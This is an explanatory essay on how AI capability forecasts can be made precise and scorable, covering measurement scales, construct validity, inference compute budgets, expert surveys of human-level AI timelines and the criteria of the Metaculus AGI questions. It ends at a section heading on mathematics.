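# Precise measures and loose notions of capability in AI forecasting

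## What a forecast of AI capability has to specify

A forecast of AI capability is a claim about what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at some later date. Companies use such forecasts to plan investments, and governments use them to decide which risks to prepare for. In the careful sense, capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, for example whether it can write a working program or find a flaw in a computer network. In everyday use the term is looser, like "intelligence" or "progress". People mostly agree on which of two systems is more capable, but the term doesn't specify a number or a date. Checking a forecast therefore requires a measurable quantity to stand in for capability, such as a test score or a growth rate.

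The claim that AI will soon be twice as capable is too vague to score. A hypothetical version that could be scored is that by 31 December 2027, at least one model on sale to the public, working with a command line and 10 million tokens per task, will pass the automatic checks on 80% of a fixed sample of programming tasks, where today's best model passes 40%. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and counting them is a common way to limit its computing. This version specifies a system, its tools, a computing budget, a population of tasks, a threshold and a date. Changing any of the six could change whether the forecast comes true. For example, a company might have a stronger model that it does not sell, and the same model might pass far fewer tasks with a tenth of the tokens.

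### Making the claim scorable

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, explain why vague predictions are so hard to refute. A listener may take "might happen" to mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster can say that it almost did, or that it still will. A prediction that something will happen "soon" sets no deadline, so the forecaster can give the second answer indefinitely.

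Tetlock and colleagues describe a forecasting tournament, sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2013, in which five research programmes put probabilities on more than 200 questions about matters such as oil prices and changes of political leadership. The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who said 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and over many questions they separate good forecasters from bad ones. "AI will soon be twice as capable" can't be scored this way, because it gives no deadline or measure of capability for deciding whether o is 1 or 0.

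Resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened, supply that value. The usual check on them is the clarity test, also called the clairvoyance test, which Howard (1988) set out in *Decision Analysis*. An event passes if a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and instrument, but has no judgement, could say whether it occurred without asking anything further. "Twice as capable" fails. The repaired forecast does better, but the clairvoyant would still have to ask whether a trial release to a few customers counts as "on sale", and how many attempts the model gets at each task.

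*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance in forecasting. Questions that resolve quickly and cleanly are often of doubtful importance, while important ones may take decades to resolve. The paper proposes looking for exact questions whose answers would change people's estimates on the important ones. In its example, the exact question is whether AI will score above 70% on APPS, a programming test, by 2030. Forecasters put the chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 at 45% if AI reaches that score and 10% if it doesn't. Whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series is just as easy to check, but the forecasters' probability of such growth is 15% either way. The paper measures this effect with a ratio, the gap between the two average estimates divided by the spread of opinion among forecasters.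 This is a sensible way to choose questions, but it captures only what forecasters believe about the link between the test and the economy, and they may all be making the same mistake.

### From a test to the notion behind it

Operationalization is the choice of a precise quantity to stand for a loose notion. Harding and Sharadin analyze it in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* using the example of Kevin, an imaginary man who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To test him, somebody has to choose which vases to show him and decide what counts as a correct verdict. A benchmark, a standard test for AI models, fixes such choices in a dataset and a scoring rule so that different laboratories can compare results. But the tasks in the dataset differ from the tasks people wanted to know about. If Kevin sees only Yuan dynasty vases, his results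 indicate how well he can spot Ming forgeries only as far as the two kinds of vase are alike.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the notion behind it. One sign that a test of an ability has construct validity is that it looks like a test of that ability. Another is that its results match those of other tests of the same ability and differ from those of tests of other abilities. Harding and Sharadin add that the test conditions should resemble those in which people will use the model, a sign they think machine learning researchers neglect.

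Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the general point as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion. The conclusion that needs the fewest assumptions is about performance on new examples from the same source as the test. Three are enough: the test data are independent of the models (nobody trained on them, for instance), the examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are plenty of them. Broader conclusions need more assumptions. Computer vision researchers long treated scores on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes, as a sign of progress in image classification generally. That inference also assumes that performance carries over to other collections, and that the tasks in those collections together amount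 to what people mean by classifying images.

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a procedure for such cases from psychological testing. Researchers state the conclusion they want, list the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Forecasters' assumptions also have to hold for models that nobody has built yet.

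### Order, steps and ratios

Even if the validity argument succeeds and higher scores do go with more capable models, that isn't enough to say one model is "twice" as capable as another. How much more is needed depends on the type of scale.

| Scale | What the numbers preserve | Rescalings that lose nothing | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any increasing function | Model B is more capable than model A |
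| Interval | Order and equal steps | y = mx + c, with m > 0 | Capability rose more this year than last |
| Ratio | Order, equal steps and a true zero | y = mx, with m > 0 | Capability doubled |

Celsius is an interval scale. The rise from 20 °C to 30 °C is half the rise from 100 °C to 120 °C, and it is still half in Fahrenheit. But 2 °C is not twice as hot as 1 °C, because the Celsius zero is a convention. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the two temperatures are 275.15 K and 274.15 K, a difference of about 0.4%.

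Exam marks count correct answers, but they don't measure ability on the same scale. As counts, they have a true zero, and six is 50% more than four. Lewis (2026) observes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that it would still be absurd to conclude that someone with 6/10 is 50% better at maths than someone with 4/10. If a third person scored 3/10, it would be no more sensible to say that the gap in ability between six and four is twice the gap between four and three. On a harder exam, the first two people might have scored three and zero, and the zero would not have meant that the second person had no mathematical ability.

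FrontierMath is a benchmark of 300 mathematics problems that are generally hard for humans. According to *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a model that solves half of them is probably better at maths than one that solves a third. Benchmark scores like these rank models but don't measure how much better one is than another.

If the best model scores 20, 40 and 60 in three successive years, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 400, 1,600 and 3,600, which preserves their order but makes progress appear to accelerate, with yearly gains of 1,200 and then 2,000. If the scores reliably show only which models are more capable, and not by how much, both series describe capability equally well, and a forecast of acceleration depends on which one the forecaster happened to plot.

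Lewis traces the difficulty to two steps between a number and what people want to know. The first goes from the measurement to the trait it measures, such as from the marks on one paper to a person's general skill at answering maths questions. The second goes from that trait to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Even if both links are fairly loose, the higher scorer is still probably the better mathematician, but the scores can be used to work out how much better only if both links are close to laws of nature.

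A precise measure is sometimes proportional to the ability we care about. A person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Football is more typical, because footballing ability does not rise in proportion to running speed, even though a stopwatch measures speed on a perfect ratio scale. In AI, the relationship between a measure and capability may even differ from one use to the next. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may be all that counts, whereas a model that made scientific breakthroughs on a small share of its attempts would already be transformative. Better statistics help mainly with constructing a measure, rather than with relating it to capability. This applies to item response theory, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one index, and to the time horizon of the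 evaluator METR, which rates models by how long their tasks take humans.

### What it is for a model to have a capability

Interpreting the scores requires deciding what it means for a model to be able to do something. Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

Marking a model's answer to a single question can mislead in three ways. The model may be right by chance, as a program that prints random tokens occasionally will be. It may fail despite having the skill, just as someone good at judging vases may misjudge one in a badly lit room. It may also use a method that only happens to give the correct answer. For example, a model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. Something similar happened with BERT, an early language model that scored highly on tests of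 whether one sentence follows from others. Researchers found that its results were largely explained by simple rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

The full definition deals with all three. A model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across test questions whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as shorthand for that explanation, without claiming that models have intentions. They also offer a practical check. If a model is really adding, its answer should change when evaluators change 23 to 24 in the question, but stay the same when they replace the plus sign with the word "plus". Evaluators set aside the outputs that fail the check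 and judge reliability on the rest. If only a few outputs remain, they support only a weak conclusion.

The phrase "some set of background conditions" is important for forecasting. These conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method for picking each next token and the software around the model. Good results under one set of conditions can establish a capability, even if the model does badly under others. Evaluators call the search for favourable conditions elicitation. A low score doesn't rule out a capability, because the evaluators may not have searched very hard.

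That makes sense as philosophy, but it would not work as a resolution criterion, because nobody can try every setting and so no failure would ever settle a question as "no". A forecaster has to write down the conditions, and the forecast then applies only to those conditions. The forecaster also has to specify which parts of a system count as the model and which count as its equipment. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function that turns a string of tokens into a score for each possible next token as the model, and they regard this boundary as largely a convention. If the software around the core becomes complex enough, they would count the whole as a new model.

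### How the computing budget changes the answer

There is now a good deal of evidence on one background condition, the computing budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with token budgets well above the usual ones. The models could summarise earlier work when they ran short of space, and could submit answers repeatedly. The table gives the average gain over the usual budget, or over the highest published budget where these vary.

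| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
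| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The first two rows matter most for anyone who has quoted a score on those tests as a model's level, but they are rough. The FrontierMath figure comes from 12 problems, and the margins of error are nearly as wide as the gains. The scoring was also generous, since one correct submission was enough, however many were wrong. In half of the runs, the model was told after each submission whether it was right, feedback that few real users could give. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it.

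HealthBench is an exception because every model levelled off within the usual budget, even though the tested budget was more than 600 times larger. Forecasters therefore cannot apply one general correction to old scores. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small because evaluators already give models large budgets there. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen and most of the co-authors also work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those two benchmarks by about 25%.

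The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimated how long a cybersecurity task could be, in human working time, before a model's chance of success fell to 80%. The best recent models reached roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. This is probably because tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, so a cap rules out the longest tasks first, and only newer models can do those. In one simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens. Two forecasters could therefore project different growth rates from the same models and tasks because they used different token budgets.

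### Explication and the thermometer

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a loose concept with an exact one. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies his account to the word "intelligence". Carnap judged how satisfactory an explication is by four standards: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness (its use in stating general laws) and simplicity. He thought it made no good sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, because the old concept is too vague to settle the matter.

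These standards can conflict. The word "fish" once included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *piscis*, giving up some similarity to the older concept because the new one was more useful to them. But a new concept can't depart too far from the old one. Chen points out that defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be very exact, but no one would accept it.

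Carnap also noticed that rival definitions may describe different concepts. Scholars who disagreed about the meaning of "probability" had two concepts in mind: the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the relative frequency of an event in the long run. No single definition could cover both. "Capability" probably also has more than one meaning. It can mean what a model can do regardless of cost or what it can do on an ordinary user's budget, and the two can differ widely, judging by AISI's figures of 2 hours and 14 hours.

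Temperature is the clearest success in turning a loose notion into a precise measure. People began with a rough sense of hotter and colder, and their first instruments were flawed. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures someone might want to measure, and neither liquid expands perfectly evenly, so mercury and alcohol scales disagree systematically. Scientists reached the modern concept by repeatedly using theory to correct their instruments and instruments to correct their theory. Lewis takes this history from Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*. The modern concept has a true zero and a link to the motion of molecules, and Carnap himself used it as an example of exactness.

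AI measurement may be at the stage of the early thermometers. Lewis hopes so but doubts that the path will be as smooth, for reasons that seem sound. Early thermometer makers could calibrate their instruments against fixed points such as freezing and boiling, and AI has very few of these. Thermometers filled with different liquids also gave nearly the same readings, while different measures of AI progress produce curves of different shapes. But a measure can be useful long before anyone finds an absolute scale for it, as Kelvin did for temperature. Football analysts, for example, have statistics that predict who will win, though no statistic has captured the essence of being good at football.

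### Five questions for any measure

A forecaster can put five questions to any precise quantity that someone offers as a stand-in for capability.

1. **Is the quantity reproducible?** Two people with the same data and the same written rules should get the same answer. For a test score, the rules have to cover tools, attempts and computing budget.
2. **Does it order systems correctly?** A higher value should go with a system that is more capable by other evidence too, and the ranking should not come from memorised answers or lucky shortcuts.
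3. **Do equal steps mean the same?** Claims about acceleration or slowdown need an interval scale, and "twice as capable" needs a true zero as well.
4. **Does it predict something that matters on new data?** The outcome should be one that people care about for its own sake, and the check should use data that played no part in building the measure.
5. **Does it hold when models and tests change?** Evaluators retire benchmarks once models have nearly solved them and write harder ones with the current models in mind. A bend in the trend may then come from the new tests, much as a mercury thermometer stops being informative once the mercury has frozen.

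## Expert surveys: two definitions of human-level AI

Published dates for human-level AI often come from surveys of researchers. In October 2023, the largest such survey up to that time collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2047 under one wording and by 2116 under another (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Each respondent saw a randomly chosen wording, so the survey is also an experiment on how much a forecast depends on its definition.

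### The two questions

One version is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about "full automation of labor", which applies the same test to occupations. An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and full automation arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". Both versions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

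Grace and colleagues wrote to every author they could reach from the six venues and offered $50 to take part. About 15% of those contacted responded. To keep the survey short, each person got a random subset of the questions, according to the *FAQ* Grace wrote for AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey. That left 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on full automation. The people who responded may be unusual, but that can't explain a difference between two groups drawn at random from among them.

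Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each set of three. They then averaged everyone's probabilities year by year. The average for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, while the average for full automation reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. The 50% years, which people often call median dates, may not reflect the view of a typical respondent. If one person is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2040 and another is certain that it never will, their average is 50% from 2040 onwards.

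The forecasts put full automation about 70 years after HLMI, which is odd. A surgeon's job is made up of tasks, including deciding what to do next and working with the nurses. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do the surgeon's job and every other job too. HLMI therefore implies full automation, or something very close to it, so full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on LessWrong, asks whether respondents really expect people to have AI that is better at everything and then "sit on that for several generations".

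### Why the dates differ

Perhaps the second group was thinking about when employers would replace their workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The question excluded deployment, but some respondents may have made the same mistake as the review, since "automation of labor" usually refers to changes in workplaces. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the same group expected truck driving and retail sales to become automatable before 2047, and employers can be slow to replace those workers too.

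The way people picture occupations seems a better explanation. Before the main question, the second group estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would become automatable. They also named a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and gave a date for it. Jobs in computing and mathematics were the most common choice, followed by jobs in the sciences. Full automation can't come before the last job is automatable, so anyone who has just named a very hard job has a reason to give a late date. Nobody asked the HLMI group to think of the hardest task, and they may have pictured more ordinary ones.

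The dates for single jobs support this. The occupation group gave later dates for a 50% chance of automating surgery, and of automating AI research, than the HLMI group gave for a 50% chance of HLMI. The contradiction therefore appears even for a single job, not only for "all occupations". Many respondents were probably working out their answers on the spot, since only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. A later survey could test this explanation by dropping the list of jobs for half of the occupation group, or by asking half of the HLMI group to name the hardest task first.

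Another difference is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the other group may have allowed for wars and other disasters. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the average probability around 2050 is about 50% for HLMI and 20% for full automation. For disasters alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to think it about 60% likely that one would stop AI research before then, which seems far too high.

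The format of the question also matters. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, and the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. A person with one settled view should describe the same curve either way. In fact, the fixed-years format put even odds on HLMI 34 years away, and the fixed-probabilities format put them only 17 years away. But Grace and colleagues used both formats for both definitions, and the gap appears in each. Adamczewski gives the median answers before any curve-fitting:

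| What respondents had to supply | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

The question format shifts the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by about two decades, and the definition of human-level AI shifts the date by about five decades, even among people who answered in the same format.

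Adamczewski also found that opinion on full automation is polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gives a probability near zero and another gives a probability near one. The date of 2116 falls between two camps and describes neither very well. In his reconstruction of the original method, the average for full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843, partly because some people think that it will never happen. (Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years.)

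He resolves this by treating the two questions as versions of one, pooling the answers with equal weight and taking medians, which gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2073. That is reasonable for someone who needs a single number. But respondents evidently understood the two questions differently, and the 2073 date depends on weighting them equally.

Another question in the survey gives some support to the earlier date. It asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level during their time in it. Extending those rates in a straight line gives a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This evidence is weak because nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before AI as a whole did.

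### Three rounds of the same questions

Grace ran nearly identical surveys in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, which 352 researchers answered.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
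| Gap between the 50% dates | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |
| Answers (HLMI, full automation) | 259, 97 | 461, 202 | 1,714, 774 |

The gap between the HLMI and full automation dates appears in every survey, so it isn't a fluke of one sample. It is much larger than any shift in the HLMI date, which barely changed in six years and then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, after ChatGPT launched. The full automation date first moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, although the first two estimates came from small groups.

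The drop between 2022 and 2023 is statistically significant for both definitions. The 2023 survey added four venues, but authors from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's, so the new invitations probably didn't cause the drop. The drop is good evidence that researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 2047 and 2116.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". The April 2026 review of forecasts still used the 2023 dates as the latest from a large expert survey. More recent news about researchers' opinions has concerned policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

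### What newer panels ask

Some survey designers have tried to define human-level AI more precisely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, changed "every task" to more than 90% of the economically relevant tasks in O\*NET, a US database of occupations. Other forecasters have replaced "human-level" with a list of exams and games, or with a rate of economic growth.

The most detailed recent definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) from April and May 2026.

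| Source and term | Work covered | Whom the machine must beat | Cost limit | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | It becomes feasible |
| Grace and colleagues, full automation | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people | It becomes feasible |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, HLMI | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task in 2019 | None | Machines are collectively able to do it |
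| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job | A professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 | Five times the cost of human labour | The system is on sale, and most of the panel agrees that AGI exists |

The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

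It would be easy to misreport the 2050 figure, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the event doesn't happen this century. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.5 gives only a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is some time around 2057. (This is rough, because it combines the medians of separate answers.)

In most respects this AGI is easier to achieve than HLMI. It doesn't have to drive a truck or perform surgery, it can leave a tenth of the tasks to people, and it can cost five times as much as a worker. Yet the panel's date is slightly later than the one researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. Some of the difference may be because the panel consists of different people and its AGI must be on sale and widely recognised. Still, published dates do not always get later as their definitions get more demanding.

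Even this definition isn't completely fixed. A footnote to the same results describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than beating someone at the 90th percentile.

A question about whether the panel will agree can eventually be settled by counting the votes, but it can also cause confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's first report, originally presented 23% as the probability of a "rapid progress" scenario. After readers objected, the institute reworded it as the share of panellists whom forecasters expected to choose that scenario. These claims are very different, because someone could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and still be nearly certain that progress won't be rapid.

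The panel also rates AI's likely impact by 2040, without reference to human-level AI, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10. Among experts who answered twice, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The direction of this change is informative, but the scale only ranks the levels, while an average treats the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture.

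Another approach is to ask people about work they know well. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and staff at the AI company Anthropic. Of the adults, 39% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then. Among Anthropic staff, the figures are 91% and over half. These answers don't contradict each other, because the two questions set different bars. They resemble the pattern in the Grace survey, where respondents expected impressive feats sooner than the automation of a particular job.

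### Reading a headline about expert forecasts

A headline such as "Experts expect human-level AI by 2047" would mean that researchers who answered one question in 2023 gave, on average, a 50% chance that machines could by then do every task better and more cheaply than people. It wouldn't mean that most of them expected this by then, or that they agreed. In Adamczewski's pooled data, the middle half of respondents' estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

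Readers also usually hear only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the date for full automation. Changes between surveys are safer to rely on than the dates themselves, provided the wording stays the same and the respondents are similar, as in 2022 and 2023.

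Headlines that use "may" are even less informative. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) has the subtitle "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year", which gives no probability. The 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, so an editor could have announced that AI may outdo people at every task within four years. The same survey would also have supported a headline that experts don't expect machines to be able to do every job until the 22nd century.

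## Exams, games and olympiads as tests for general AI

A forecaster can pick a few tests and ask when one system will pass them all, instead of asking when machines will do every task. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has had two such questions open since 2020, one on the date of the first "weakly general" AI system and the other on the date of the first "general" one. People often quote the answers as forecasts of AGI, and it is unclear how many of the forecasters themselves have read the detailed criteria.

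### What the two questions require

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) lists four tests that a typical college-educated person should find easy. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) lists harder tests.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test |
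| Language and knowledge | 90% on Winograd questions | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad exam called MMLU |
| Problem solving | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test |
| Games and robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play, from the screen alone | Assemble a complicated model car |

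In a Turing test, judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In a Winograd question, the test-taker must work out what a pronoun refers to when only common sense can settle the answer. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. Montezuma's Revenge is a 1980s Atari game that AI researchers struggled with for years because a player has to make many correct moves before scoring any points.

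Both questions require a single system. For the weaker one, the system must also be able to explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game. These rules exclude a bundle of four specialist programs, but they still allow one network trained on exactly these four tests that can do little else.

The harder question can resolve in three ways, according to the copy of its rules on the prediction market Manifold: someone demonstrates a system that passes every test, a system's developers state confidently and credibly that it could pass, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it would. The last two routes help with tests that nobody wants to run, but they bring back some of the judgement that the list of tests was supposed to remove.

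### How the dates moved

In the early 2020s, Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The median was 18 October 2025 when traders began betting on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. The table continues the series from February 2025, when the median was 2026.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
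|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

When 18 October 2025 arrived, the median for weakly general AI was still two years away. This may be partly because AI was disappointing people, since the Metaculus date for general AI also moved more than three years later during 2025. But as the date for weakly general AI came close, forecasters probably also had to think less about what AI could do and more about whether anybody would run the listed tests and get Metaculus to accept the results.

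Both questions were still open in the latest list from Metaculus. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. On a related question, the median forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence is 28.1 months. If weakly general AI arrives in September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI, which requires a system that can pass an exam, hold a conversation and assemble a model car. Taken literally, these forecasts conflict, but medians from different groups of forecasters don't have to be consistent.

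### Which tests keep the weaker question open

Some people think AI met the weaker question's criteria in substance years ago. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about one of OpenAI's agents, calls the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, the year of the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing program Agent57. On this view, only the Montezuma's Revenge clause keeps it open. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick made a similar point in February 2026, according to Blockchain News. But GPT-3 and Agent57 were separate programs, so they didn't meet the requirement that one system do everything.

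By September 2026 a single system, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, had done harder things in games. It won the notoriously difficult dungeon game NetHack on its third attempt, and *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that it also wrote the software that connected it to the game. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026).

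Neither result satisfies the clause, which requires learning from the screen with standard controls. Astra played NetHack through a text terminal and could consult the game's source code. But if the clause was meant to test whether an AI can learn a new game quickly, ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence than Montezuma's Revenge, because walkthroughs of the older game are widely available online.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. Judges can target whatever a machine turns out to be bad at, while an exam stays the same. Metaculus staff also read the Turing test clause as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute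 conversations with the model and a person. But their judges were students and online volunteers, and experts with more time might have done better. On a separate question, Metaculus forecasters have predicted that an AI will first pass a long, informed, adversarial test in May 2029.

Delays can also have causes that have little to do with ability. The Loebner Prize no longer runs and never awarded its silver medal, so somebody would have to stage an equivalent. A trader on Manifold complained that such questions also depend on a company building a model that poses as human, when the leading companies train theirs not to. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* points out that imitating human typing errors helped programs fool judges in the Loebner contests. It proposes instead that a judge train the candidate in a computer-based job over several days and compare its work with a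 skilled person's.

Even the SAT clause is hard to verify. Language models are trained on a large part of the internet, and their developers rarely publish the training data, so an outsider can't confirm that it contains fewer than ten SAT exams.

The AI Forecasting Dictionary, an open-source collection of definitions launched in 2019, described this kind of trap before either Metaculus question opened. Its example was forecasting when AI will play the game Angry Birds better than any human. Few people were working on the yearly contest, and results had declined, so the date depended mostly on whether somebody with money and skill took an interest. Something similar has probably happened to the question on weakly general AI. Its exam and game clauses look satisfied in substance, but its Turing clause is still in real doubt, and the forecast date mixes that doubt with guesses about who will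 bother to run a test.

The harder question faces the same obstacles, and the model car is another. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of Astra's release, "I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. A developer's statement can resolve the Metaculus question only if it addresses the listed criteria, and Brockman's didn't. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimization rather than general intelligence.

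### Mathematics: the right event, the wrong year

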